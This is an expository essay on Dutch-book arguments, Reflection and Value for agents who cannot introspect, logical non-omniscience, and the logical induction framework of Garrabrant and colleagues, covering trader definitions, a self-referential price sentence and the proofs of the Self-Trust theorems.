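Value and Reflection are equivalent for a person who is sure to know her own future credences. The easier direction to see is that Reflection implies Value. If her present credences, conditional on having particular credences tomorrow, match those future credences, then the choice she would make tomorrow is the one she would make now on the supposition that she will have them, so she can't expect to lose by waiting.

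For the other direction, suppose she violates Reflection. She is 0.4 confident of A, given that tomorrow she will have a particular set of credences that includes 0.6 in A. Consider a ticket that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if A is true, with a refund if her credences tomorrow are anything else. If she ends up with those credences and knows it, she will buy the ticket. But by her present credences she should refuse it, because she expects to lose 10 cents if the ticket isn't refunded. So she doesn't want to leave the decision to her future self, which violates Value.

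This argument fails if she might not know her own credences, because she might not know whether the bet stands. Suppose the non-introspective person can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, with a refund unless her credence in tails tomorrow is 0.5. If the coin lands tails, her credence tomorrow will be 0.5, but she will still pay up to $1 for the ticket, because as far as she knows, either the coin landed tails and the ticket wins, or it landed heads and she gets a refund. She would pay the same today, so her present and future selves agree about the bet even though she violates Reflection.

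The third kind of bookie can therefore use van Fraassen's argument only against people who know their own credences. He also can't sell tickets at whatever price the person then thinks fair, as other bookies did to exploit violations of the expectation form. According to Dorst and colleagues, Nilanjan Das showed that bookies who charge such prices can force a sure loss on some people who satisfy Value. Dorst and colleagues reply that if the price depends on the person's credence, she faces a different choice in each situation, and they doubt that her losses show irrationality.

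Dorst and colleagues suggest interpreting the same-limits condition as requiring the bookie to fix his offers in advance. Zollman and Dorst are more cautious, because such a bookie might have less information than the person. If she can see which offers she has just accepted or refused, she has evidence that he must ignore.

### Violations that vanish

Zollman and Dorst also doubt that the non-introspective person gains much by escaping the bookies who can react to her. If she learns from her own prices and refusals, she stops violating Reflection as soon as she acts on her credence, and if she doesn't, these bookies take her money.

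She can go on violating Reflection only while her actions reveal nothing. If she is offered a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails, she will accept whether or not she has become sure of heads, so accepting gives her no clue about how the coin landed. A person who had worked out that it landed tails would refuse. But she could easily find out her credence by offering herself a bet that she would accept only if she were sure of heads.

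Zollman and Dorst say that whether she is at fault for not checking depends on whether checking is more like using a brain scanner or more like drawing an obvious inference. We don't usually criticize people for not scanning their own brains.

If she really can't find out, obeying Reflection may make things worse for her. She could satisfy it by keeping her credence at 0.5 even after heads, but she would be ignoring useful evidence and would expect to make only 10 cents on the ticket on tails instead of 30. Raising her credence in heads to 0.75 today wouldn't satisfy Reflection, because if tails would still leave her credence unchanged, her expected future credence would rise to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.94. She would have to keep raising her credence until she was certain that a fair coin would land heads. Zollman and Dorst conclude that it may be rational for someone with her limits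 to be open to a Dutch book.

They don't want to base this defence simply on the assertion that she can't learn from her actions. That would come close to saying that people may violate Reflection if they can't satisfy it, and most sensible people can learn from what they do.

### Noisy credences

A more realistic explanation is that people's actions are only a rough guide to their credences. In one model from cognitive science, a person decides by imagining a few possible outcomes, each with a probability of being rainy equal to her credence in rain. Suppose her credence is 0.4 and she imagines five outcomes. There is about a 32 percent chance that at least three will be rainy, and if they are, she will accept an even bet on rain. So she can't conclude from accepting the bet that her credence is at least 0.5, and she may keep violating Reflection however often she acts.

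This also answers an objection from van Fraassen, who argued in 2023 that people who don't know their own credences could end up saying that rain is 40 percent likely but that they have no idea how likely they think it is. Zollman and Dorst reply that this sounds absurd only if we assume the first half of the sentence reliably expresses the speaker's credence. Someone can guess 40 percent and add that her real opinion might be 30 or 50 without sounding odd.

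Noise makes Dutch books harder to define, however. Even the person with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails will sometimes refuse one of the bookie's two tickets, so she loses money on average but not for certain. Zollman and Dorst suggest applying the test to her underlying credences and ignoring the noise. But if the bookie can infer those credences from her actions, so can she, and her violations disappear again. If neither of them may learn anything about tomorrow's credences, the bookie has to fix his offers in advance, and the test becomes Value. Zollman and Dorst worry that this restriction is chosen to get the desired result. They leave open whether a bookie who knows only what she knows about the noise could beat her in some other way, and whether he could do so without also beating people whose underlying credences obey the laws of probability.

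No reply to Zollman and Dorst seems to have appeared in print since *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published their paper.

### Earlier ways to excuse limited reasoners

Philosophers had been trying to make Dutch books fairer to limited reasoners since at least 1967, when Ian Hacking proposed changing which possibilities count. A Dutch book has to make the person lose money in every possible world, and the usual argument counts only logically possible worlds. Hacking counts every world the person has not yet ruled out, even contradictory ones. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops this proposal and calls such worlds "personally possible".

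In Briggs's boat race, a person has credence 0.3 that the red boat will win, 0.3 that the blue boat will win, and 0.8 in a third sentence, which says that one or the other will win. Suppose the third sentence is worded in such a complicated way that she hasn't yet worked out what it means. She then can't rule out a world where it is true and neither boat wins. The bookie's three bets would make her 80 cents in that world, so by Hacking's test there is no Dutch book against her. Once she understands the sentence, she can rule that world out, and she is certain to lose at least 20 cents.

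The requirements therefore become stricter as she learns more. When she knows only that the third sentence means "red or blue", her credence in it can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. Once she also realizes that the two boats can't both win, her credence has to be exactly 0.6.

Sinan Dogramaci objects that a rule like this might require nothing, since for any logical truth it might be reasonable for someone to doubt it. Pettigrew replies that each person may still have to be certain of some logical truths, even if there are none that everybody must be certain of. For example, Pettigrew has proved one simple formula many times while teaching logic, and would be irrational to doubt it now.

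Hacking's test and the same-limits condition can give different results for someone who could easily work something out but hasn't. Pettigrew describes a first-year student who has just learned to use truth tables and is about to test a formula whose table has only four rows. Until she finishes, she has not ruled out the worlds where the formula is false, so her doubt is acceptable under Hacking's test. But a bookie with the same training could fill in the table and profit from her without exceeding her abilities. To decide whether that is fair, we have to specify how much time each of them gets.

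Daniel Garber relaxed the laws of probability in another way, to explain how evidence that scientists already have can support a new theory. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, so learning of it could not have made Einstein more confident in his theory. Discovering that his theory implied the anomaly could have, but someone who already knew every logical truth would have had nothing to discover. As Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Garber treats "the theory implies the evidence" as a separate sentence in which a person can have almost any credence. The main restriction is that if she is certain of the theory and of the implication, she must be certain of the evidence. She must also still know every truth of the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". Eells supports the general strategy but thinks that neither Garber's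 version nor a related one by Richard Jeffrey is adequate.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit Hacking and Eells with the idea behind their theory of logical induction. They say that the bookie in the traditional argument can exploit a person if he knows just one logical fact that she doesn't, so she is safe only if she knows every logical fact. They limit the bookie to polynomial-time computation instead of adding impossible worlds. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, also models betting on unproven mathematics, where traders with limited computing resources look for a sure profit.

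## What a polynomial-time trader can see and compute

Calculation alone can settle whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output. A person may not know the input, which might depend on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may know both the program and the input but not have had time to work out the result. The second kind is called logical uncertainty.

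The laws of probability require certainty about every provable claim, including what a digit is when it can be calculated. Yet for someone who hasn't done the calculation, a credence of about 10 percent that the digit is a 7 is more sensible than certainty. Garrabrant and colleagues want a standard by which 10 percent is a good price for such a sentence and 90 percent is a bad one. They do this by limiting the bookie's computing time.

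Prices of this kind could also help a program predict another program's choice. As *Math for AI safety* explains, a program that cooperates only when it can prove a certain statement within its time budget treats all unproven cases alike. A price can rise or fall during the search for a proof.

### Markets and theorems

In this theory, a market is a program that sets a price between 0 and 1 each day for every sentence of a formal language. The price is for one share, which pays $1 if the sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues picture someone filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Each entry records what she believes that day, which may differ from what she could work out with more time. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count a much longer row of ones. She has to enter a price today for the sentence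 saying that the longer sum is even, though she may not count the ones until next week.

A second program, the deductive process, publishes a growing list of established sentences. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof has a million characters first appears on day one million, but a good market should price it near $1 long before then.

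The list also determines what shares might be worth. Garrabrant and colleagues define a world as a way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the list on a given day and obeys the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". Some worlds may be mathematically impossible even though the list doesn't yet rule them out. Worlds in this sense resemble those in Hacking's test for Dutch books.

### Traders and exploitation

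A trader is a program that outputs a formula each day, given only the number of the day. The formula turns the market's prices, up to and including that day's, into orders to buy and sell. A polynomial-time trader limited to n³ steps on day n, for example, has a thousand steps to write its formula on day 10 and a billion on day 1,000.

One of the simplest traders compares the price of a sentence A with the price of its double negation, "not not A", using a program that contains nothing about what A means. The trader buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, and the number of shares it trades of each equals the price gap in dollars. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share in A for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share in "not not A" for 5. The two sentences have the same truth value in every world, so the payoffs cancel and the trader keeps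 1 cent.

If the gap stays at 10 cents, the trader makes a cent a day forever, at no risk. Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation in general by valuing a trader's total cash and shares each day in every world that still fits the list. A trader exploits a market if these values, over all days and worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

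A market can therefore make mistakes, as long as they don't add up to an unlimited profit for any trader. Suppose the gap between the prices of A and "not not A" is 1/n dollars on day n. The trader above then makes 1/n² dollars on day n, and its total profit never reaches $1.65. But a trader that multiplied all these orders by n would make 1/n dollars on day n. Its total profit would grow without limit, although it would take 12,367 days to reach $10. A logical inductor has to close the gap faster than 1/n.

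The lower limit allows a trader to take some risk at first. Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence joins the list on day 10, the trader has spent $4.50 by day 9 and would lose it all in a world where the sentence was false. From day 10 no such world remains, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and gains another 50 cents each day after.

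Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. A trader might spend $5 on ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each. Once "A or B" is on the list, these shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if neither A nor B ever joins the list. This is why the definition values shares by their worth in each remaining world instead of waiting for them to pay out.

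### What a trader has to work with

A trader can use past and present prices but not future ones. It can also trade again later, so some of its strategies are diachronic in the same sense as van Fraassen's. Suppose the price of a sentence keeps falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60. A trader that buys one share at each low and sells it at each high makes more than 20 cents each time. The investor whose opinion of his shares fell overnight lost money only once, but a market whose prices swing like this forever loses an unlimited amount. A logical inductor can't lose an unlimited amount to such a trader, so the price of every sentence in it settles to a limit.

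This trader has to limit its stakes. If it held 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, it would profit from every cycle, but its possible loss while holding the shares would keep growing. A trader with no limit on its possible losses doesn't count as exploiting the market, so Garrabrant and colleagues have it hold at most one share at a time.

A trader can calculate as well as read prices. On day n it has time to compute the nth digit of pi, so that day's price for "the nth digit is a 7" must end up near $1 or near zero. No known method would let it compute the digit in position 2ⁿ in time; on day 20, that position is past the millionth. If those digits are as hard to predict as they seem, the day-n price for "the digit in position 2ⁿ is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

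A trader doesn't always need to work out whether a sentence is true. For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, however long the program would take to run. A trader can buy a share in the latest of these sentences whenever it costs less than 90 cents, then wait for that sentence to join the list of proved sentences before buying another, making at least 10 cents each time. A logical inductor must therefore price the nth sentence close to $1 by day n when n is large, even if the program won't finish running on input n until much later.

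To wait in this way, the trader has to check whether a bet has settled, but the deductive process may be too slow for the trader to run in full. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by having the trader run the check for only n steps on day n. If the check has given no answer by then, the trader treats the bet as open. It may therefore wait longer than necessary, but it never treats an open bet as settled.

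### A sentence about its own price

A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in what the trader buys. For example, a trader can't buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, but it can buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change steadily from buying to selling in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this restriction as the trader seeing prices with limited precision.

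They need the restriction because of sentences like "my price today is below 50 cents". A technique of Kurt Gödel's makes it possible to write such a sentence for each day. Call today's sentence L. It is true if the market prices it below 50 cents today, and false otherwise. A trader that could apply the abrupt rule would always pick the winning side:

| Today's price of L | L is | Trade | Profit |
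|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | true | buy one share | 70 cents |
| 49 cents | true | buy one share | 51 cents |
| 50 cents | false | sell one share | 50 cents |
| 80 cents | false | sell one share | 80 cents |

If traders could use rules that change abruptly with price, a trader could profit at any price the market set. By waiting for each bet to settle before placing the next, it would exploit every market, so no logical inductor could exist.

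The market can avoid losing much to a trader that follows the gradual rule. At exactly 50 cents, L is false and its shares are worthless, but this trader does nothing and so makes no money. The market can't keep the price at exactly 50 cents forever, because a trader that sold a share every time would then always win. But it can set the price slightly below 50 cents on some days, which makes L true, and the gradual trader gains very little from such small differences.

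Continuity has the same role in the general proof that logical inductors exist. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that combines polynomial-time traders into one large trader, adding more each day. It gives each trader a budget and a small weight, so that the rest can never lose enough to cancel out the profits of one that exploits the market. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader would buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, since those trades can't make a profit.

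Such prices exist if the combined trader's orders change continuously with prices. The proof raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping the price between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged, and those are the prices the program needs. The program finds a close approximation by trying one set of prices after another. At the approximate prices, the combined trader can make at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which never adds up to more than $1. It therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any of the polynomial-time traders it combines.

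Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a theorem about L, called Paradox Resistance. For any fraction p between 0 and 1, a logical inductor's price for each day's sentence "my price today is below p" approaches p over time. If p is 80 cents, a trader could make more than 20 cents each time if the price kept falling below 79, and more than 80 cents each time if it kept rising above 81.

Once the price is very close to 80 cents, no polynomial-time trader can profit by guessing whether it is above or below 80. A buyer makes about 20 cents if the sentence is true and loses about 80 if it is false, so she breaks even if 80 percent of the sentences are true, and the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns an extremely precise brain scanner. The friend asks her how confident she is that at ten o'clock tomorrow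 she will be less than 80 percent confident of this very claim. If her confidence were clearly above or below 80 percent, she would have a reason to move it back, so she ends up so close to 80 percent that she can't tell what the scanner will show.

### Computing power as foresight

Continuity stops a trader from reading the exact price of L off the market, but the trader might still calculate it. The market and the deductive process are both programs, so every future price is already fixed. The definition of a logical inductor covers every polynomial-time trader, including those whose programs contain a copy of the market's program. With enough time, such a trader could run the copy one day ahead and know tomorrow's prices today, which would give it the foresight of Christensen's prescient bookie.

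This is true only when nothing outside the market affects its prices. If prices also depended on tomorrow's weather, a trader could not compute them from the program alone.

In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, Svozil (2026) proves a related result about ordinary assets. If a program generates a price that changes every day, a trader with that program can calculate each change in advance and profit from it by buying before a rise or selling short before a fall.

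Svozil also proves that every computable trader has a price path on which it never makes a profit. The price falls when the trader is about to hold the asset and rises when the trader is about to bet against it. Suppose a trader holds one share on the first day and shorts one share on the second, and the price moves by 10 percent each day. The price falls from $100 to $90, which loses the trader $10, and then rises to $99, which loses another $9. The two results are consistent because in each the winner is designed with knowledge of the other's program. Neither would ever move if each had to finish running the other's program before making its own move.

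A forum post, *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, compares an ordinary logical inductor with one that can withstand traders with more computing time. The ordinary one prices certain self-referential sentences at close to 50 cents. The stronger one must price them close to $1 or $0, whichever is correct, because those traders have time to calculate the answers.

The average of the two markets prices the true sentences at about 75 cents and the false ones at about 25. An ordinary polynomial-time trader can't compute which sentences are true, but it can tell from these prices, which a more powerful computation helped to set. It can buy the true sentences and sell the false ones, waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, and earn about 25 cents each time. The average of two logical inductors therefore need not be a logical inductor.

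### Why a stronger trader always wins

The next argument uses only the definitions in *Logical Induction*, though it is not taken from that paper. It shows that for every computable market, including every computable logical inductor, there is a computable trader that exploits it.

Take any such market, and suppose the deductive process eventually lists every theorem of Peano arithmetic. Build a trader whose program contains a copy of the market's program and a copy of the deductive process. Each day it does the following:

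1. It checks whether its last bet has settled. If not, it places no order.
2. Otherwise, it runs its copy of the market to calculate today's price of today's sentence L.
3. If that price is below 50 cents, it writes the order "buy one share of L". If not, it writes "sell one share of L".

The third step satisfies the continuity requirement, even though it uses an abrupt rule, because the program applies that rule before writing the form. Continuity restricts only how the orders on the finished form respond to prices. The order on this form is to buy or sell one share whatever the price turns out to be, and a constant order is continuous.

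The trader makes at least 50 cents on each bet, as in the table above. It risks at most 50 cents on each bet, because it pays less than 50 cents when it buys, and when it sells it receives at least 50 cents and may have to pay out $1. It never has more than one bet open, so its total losses cannot exceed 50 cents in any world that fits the list.

Every bet settles eventually, because the price of L on a given day is the result of a finite calculation. Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any finite calculation, so the list will eventually show whether L was true. After 100 settled bets, the trader is at least $50 ahead in every remaining world, and after 1,000 it is at least $500 ahead. Each bet might take millions of days to settle, but exploitation can take any amount of time. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while its losses stay bounded.

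The same construction shows that no logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can run in polynomial time. Suppose one did. The trader could then calculate today's price of L, and so carry out its second step, in polynomial time. For the first step, it could use the shortened check that stops after n steps. It would also have to reconstruct its earlier bets, but on day n there are fewer than n earlier days, and each takes polynomial time. The whole trader would then run in polynomial time and exploit the market, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

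This fits what Garrabrant and colleagues say about running times. They give no definite figure for their own program because its speed depends on the order in which it goes through the traders and the possible prices. But they remark that stricter limits on the traders, such as n² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. Their program also has to simulate more and more traders, with higher and higher polynomial limits, so its running time probably outgrows any particular polynomial.

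The argument assumes that the axioms are consistent and strong enough to describe the market's program, since otherwise there may be no sentence like L to bet on. It also assumes that the trader can buy or sell a share without moving the price. In Garrabrant and colleagues' program, prices respond only to polynomial-time traders, so the stronger trader's orders don't affect them. Adding the stronger trader to the program would create a new market with its own version of L, and a still stronger trader could exploit that market.

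The argument does not require the traders' time limit to be polynomial. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) say that the polynomial limit is not crucial to the definition, and another forum post, *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, calls it "rather arbitrary". The post defines inductors that withstand exponential-time traders and shows how to get one from an ordinary logical inductor by using only its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. By the nth of these days, a polynomial-time trader has more steps available than an exponential-time trader would need for day n.

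An inductor of this kind can't run in exponential time, for the same reason an ordinary one can't run in polynomial time. One can keep raising the limit on the traders' running time, but if one removes it and admits every computable trader, every computable market can be exploited.

### Why the exploiter has to be weaker

Zollman and Dorst proposed giving the bookie the same limits as the person. This gives the bookie too much power when the person has to price sentences about her own prices. If he has enough time to repeat her reasoning, he can calculate her price for L and choose his side before she posts it. She could work this out and know in advance that she would lose, so she would be incoherent by their definition.

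Yet she could do nothing to avoid the loss. If she posts less than 50 cents, he buys, and if she posts 50 cents or more, he sells. Obeying the laws of probability would protect her from an ordinary Dutch book, but no set of prices is safe against a bookie who can calculate her price for L, so losing to him doesn't show that her prices are bad. The test can distinguish good prices from bad ones only if the exploiter is weaker than the person who sets them.

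Limiting the bookie's computing time isn't enough by itself, because a bookie who can't calculate her price for L could still wait until she posts it, read it exactly and pick the winning side. Van Fraassen's bookie already reads prices in this way, and he would beat everyone if he could bet on L. Logical induction therefore needs two restrictions. The time limit prevents the trader from calculating today's exact price, and continuity prevents him from acting on an exact reading of it.

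A trader doesn't always need more computing power than the market to beat it. Svozil describes a market whose price always rises, so a trader that always buys makes money. Such losses count against a market because someone with far more computing power than the trader could have found the pattern and corrected the price.

To get this protection, a person has to do much more calculation than her opponents. Someone who can spend only polynomial time on her beliefs can't be a logical inductor, and could at best withstand traders with tighter limits than her own. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their method would work just as well with traders limited to linear time, where the number of steps grows only in proportion to n. The resulting market would lack some of the properties they prove for logical inductors, since there would be fewer traders to enforce them.

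## The self-trust that follows from resisting such traders

A logical inductor sets prices for sentences about its own later prices, such as "on day 1,000 the price of A will be above 70 cents". If those prices were inconsistent with today's price for A, a trader could exploit the inconsistency, as van Fraassen's bookie does. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues prove four theorems (4.12.1 to 4.12.4) about how closely the prices must agree. The first two are versions of the expectation form of Reflection, and the last two come close to Reflection itself.

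### Four theorems about later prices

The theorems compare day n with a later day f(n). The function f, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a deferral function, must satisfy f(n) > n and be computable in time polynomial in f(n). The later day might be tomorrow, day 2ⁿ, or the day a slow calculation finishes. In the last case, one can ask how far today's prices defer to prices that will take the answer into account.

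The second condition lets traders recognize when the day to which a question was deferred has arrived. On day 1,024, a trader may need to recognize that today is f(10), the day to which the market deferred a question on day 10. It can compute f for each earlier day in turn, abandoning any calculation that runs too long for the answer to be 1,024.

A market trades only sentences, so it prices a quantity, such as a future price, through a bundle of them. On day 100, its expectation of a quantity X between 0 and 1 is the price of a bundle containing a hundredth of a share in each of the sentences "X is above 0", "X is above 0.01" and so on, up to "X is above 0.99". If X turns out to be 0.62, the first 62 sentences are true and the bundle pays 62 cents. On day n the bundle has n sentences. When X is a future price, this bundle is the market's version of the credence ticket, which paid whatever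 the person's credence turned out to be.

Here Pₙ and Eₙ are the prices and expectations on day n, and m is f(n). Each day n has its own sentence Aₙ and quantity Xₙ, which a program must be able to write down in time polynomial in n. The sign ≈ means the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows.

The first theorem, Expected Future Expectations, says that today's estimate of a quantity matches today's estimate of the later estimate:

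Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ))

No Expected Net Update says the same about the price of a sentence:

Pₙ(Aₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(Aₙ))

This is the expectation form of Reflection, and on its own it falls well short of trust. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market that prices a sentence at 50 cents and assigns probability 1 to the claim that this price will later fall to zero if the sentence is true and rise to $1 if it is false. The expected later price is still 50 cents, so this theorem doesn't rule the case out.

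The third theorem, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, does. It multiplies both sides by a weight wₘ between 0 and 1, which a formula computes from the market's prices up to day m:

Eₙ(Xₙ × wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ)

The weight picks out some of the possible futures, for example by being 1 if the later price of the sentence is high and 0 if it is low. In the insane market, a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true and its later price is high is worth nothing today, because that never happens. A ticket that pays the later price when that price is high is worth 50 cents. The theorem requires the two tickets to have the same value in the limit, so no logical inductor can keep expecting to react this way.

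The formula for the weight must vary continuously with the prices, like a trader's orders, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues use a soft indicator instead, with a width δ over which it rises:

| Price x | Soft indicator for "x is above p" |
|---|---|
| p or less | 0 |
| between p and p + δ | (x − p) / δ |
| p + δ or more | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.70 and a width of 0.02, prices of 0.70 or less get no weight, a price of 0.705 gets a weight of 0.25, and prices of 0.72 or more get full weight.

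The last theorem, Self-Trust, uses this weight. Let 1(Aₙ) be the quantity that is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and let sₙ be the soft indicator for "the price of Aₙ on day m is above pₙ". Then

Eₙ(1(Aₙ) × sₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(sₙ)

where ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(sₙ) gives a rough reading: the probability of Aₙ now, given that its later price will be above pₙ, is at least pₙ. A market that prices a sentence at 20 cents today should still give it a probability of at least 0.95, on the supposition that its later price will be above 95 cents.

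A consistent, sufficiently strong proof system can't trust itself in the corresponding sense of proving, for every sentence, "if this system proves the sentence, the sentence is true". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove this even for a contradiction. Self-Trust replaces proof with a high price, and it covers conclusions the market reached from patterns as well as from proofs.

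### A hedge that needs no forecast

The first two theorems use the same trade as the bookie with a credence ticket. If a share in Aₙ is cheaper on day n than the ticket on its later price, a trader buys the share, sells the ticket, and reverses both trades on day f(n). The trader keeps roughly the difference without predicting the later price. Nobody has to prove or refute Aₙ, so the theorems apply even to sentences the axioms leave undecided.

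The profit is less certain than in the human case, where the bookie paid the person her new price, because here the market has to price the ticket on day f(n) and might misprice it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore first prove that a logical inductor's estimates of its own current prices become accurate. If Aₙ costs 62 cents today and a ticket that pays today's price of Aₙ costs 50 cents, a trader can buy the ticket and wait for the list of theorems to show that it pays 62 cents.

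### How the proofs go

The published proof of Expected Future Expectations doesn't set up this trade directly. It begins on day m, when the market's estimate of Xₙ must agree with its estimate of that estimate:

Eₘ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₘ(Eₘ(Xₙ))

This is the accuracy result just described, applied to quantities. To use it on the right days, Garrabrant and colleagues define a new sequence that contains Xₙ on day f(n) and 0 on every other day. The conditions on f ensure that a program can write this sequence quickly enough. Read literally, the definition fails if f sends two different days to the same later day, because that day is then assigned two quantities. Using a weighted mixture of the two, a device they use in another proof, should fix this.

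The number f(n) may be too long to write out in the time available on day n. If f(n) is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, then f(20) has more than 300,000 digits. The sentences that the market prices on day n therefore refer to the later day as "the output of this program on input n". The axioms prove that this description and the written-out number name the same day, so by day m the market's expectations are the same under either name, up to a vanishing error.

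The proof then returns to day n using a theorem called Expectation Preemptive Learning. By this theorem, if the price of each bundle in an efficiently generated sequence will at some point reach 50 cents, then in the limit the nth bundle must already cost at least 50 cents on day n. A matching result holds for prices that will at some point fall. Garrabrant and colleagues apply both results to the hedged position, Xₙ minus the ticket on its later estimate. Its price is about zero on day m, so it must also be about zero on day n, which completes the proof.

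No Expected Net Update needs only one extra fact, that the price of a sentence matches the expectation of the quantity 1(Aₙ).

In the version under conditionals, the weight wₘ is known on day m because it depends only on prices up to that day. If the weight is 0.25, a ticket that pays Xₙ × wₘ is then worth a quarter of Xₙ, and a ticket that pays Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ is worth a quarter of the current estimate of Xₙ. Those two values agree on day m, and Preemptive Learning implies that they also agree on day n.

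Self-Trust adds one inequality. The soft indicator is zero unless the later price is above pₙ, so the later price times the indicator is at least pₙ times the indicator. This inequality holds on day m and, by Preemptive Learning again, on day n. It would fail if the indicator were positive for any price below pₙ.

### Keeping the losses bounded

The trading happens in the proof of Preemptive Learning, where a trader buys a bundle when it is cheap and sells it once its price has risen by a fixed margin. The trader doesn't need to know the date f(n) because it checks the price every day, and the earlier steps guarantee that it will eventually be able to sell.

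A trader that is sure to profit from each bundle may still fail to exploit the market, because it may have to wait too long for its money. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that spends $1 every day on a bundle, and can resell the bundle it bought on day n for $2, but not until day 4n. By day 1,000 it has spent $1,000 and resold 250 bundles for $500. By day 4,000 it is $2,000 behind. If the unsold bundles are worthless in some world that the list of theorems hasn't ruled out, its possible losses have no limit, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market. Deferral functions can make the wait much longer. If f(n) = 2ⁿ, a position opened on day n can't be closed until day 2ⁿ, so on day 1,000 the trader has closed its first nine positions and still holds the other 991.

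The solution is to give the trader a budget of one share across all its open bets. The trader counts every share those bets involve and scales down each new bet to stay within the budget. A share can't lose more than $1, so the open bets can never put the trader more than $1 behind in any remaining world.

The trader stops counting a bet against its budget once the bet's profit is guaranteed. Suppose every bet will eventually earn at least 6 cents per share traded. The trader waits until the trades it has already made guarantee 4 cents per share in every remaining world, and the trades still to come could lose at most 2 cents per share. The bet is then sure to earn at least 2 cents per share, so the trader frees that part of the budget for new bets. As with simpler bets, the trader treats the bet as open until its time-limited checks confirm the guarantee.

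The trader's holdings are therefore always worth at least −$1 plus 2 cents for every share in its completed bets. If the market kept making mistakes of a fixed size, the trader would keep completing bets and its profit would grow without limit. No polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profit at bounded risk against a logical inductor, so mistakes of any fixed size must eventually stop.

The deferral function can greatly delay the trader's profits without changing the result, because the definition of exploitation sets no deadline for them. A trader may complete one bet on day 1,000 and the next on day 10^1000.

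### In the limit, and only for some sentences

Reflection applies to a person's credences on any given day, whereas the four theorems constrain prices only in the limit. For every tolerance, such as 1 cent, there is a day after which the gap stays smaller than that, but the theorems don't specify the day, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on the speed of convergence as poor. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on finitely many days. A market could therefore violate the expectation form of Reflection by 90 cents every day for the first billion days and still be a logical inductor.

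The theorems also cover only sequences of sentences that a program can write in polynomial time. The number of sentences with n symbols grows exponentially with n, and a trader has time to consider only a tiny fraction of them on day n. The theorems therefore don't rule out a market that misjudges its later price for some sentence every day, if no efficient program can find those sentences.

The theorems are informative mainly for sequences whose sentences keep getting harder, where later prices may differ a great deal from present ones. They add little when the sequence is one fixed sentence repeated every day. A program can write that sequence, but the sentence's price settles to a limit anyway.

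Van Fraassen's bookie needs neither restriction because he can ask the person directly for a price on any claim and take her money after two days.

### A sentence that defeats sharp conditions

The soft indicator is the least intuitive part of Self-Trust. It is needed because a logical inductor can't satisfy the simpler requirement that the probability be at least p given that the later price is at least p.

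For each day n, let Lₙ be the sentence "the price of Lₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". Since Lₙ refers to its own price on day f(n), that price approaches 0.5 as n grows, by the argument for Paradox Resistance. By No Expected Net Update, the price of Lₙ on day n also approaches 0.5.

Now suppose that the price on day f(n) will be at least 0.5. On that supposition Lₙ is false, and its probability should be zero. The sharp version of Self-Trust would instead require this:

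Pₙ(Lₙ, and its later price is at least 0.5) ≳ 0.5 × Pₙ(its later price is at least 0.5)

The left side tends to zero, because the axioms refute the combined sentence for every n. The right side approaches 0.25, because "its later price is at least 0.5" is the negation of Lₙ, and the price of that negation approaches 0.5. The sharp version would therefore require zero to be at least 0.25.

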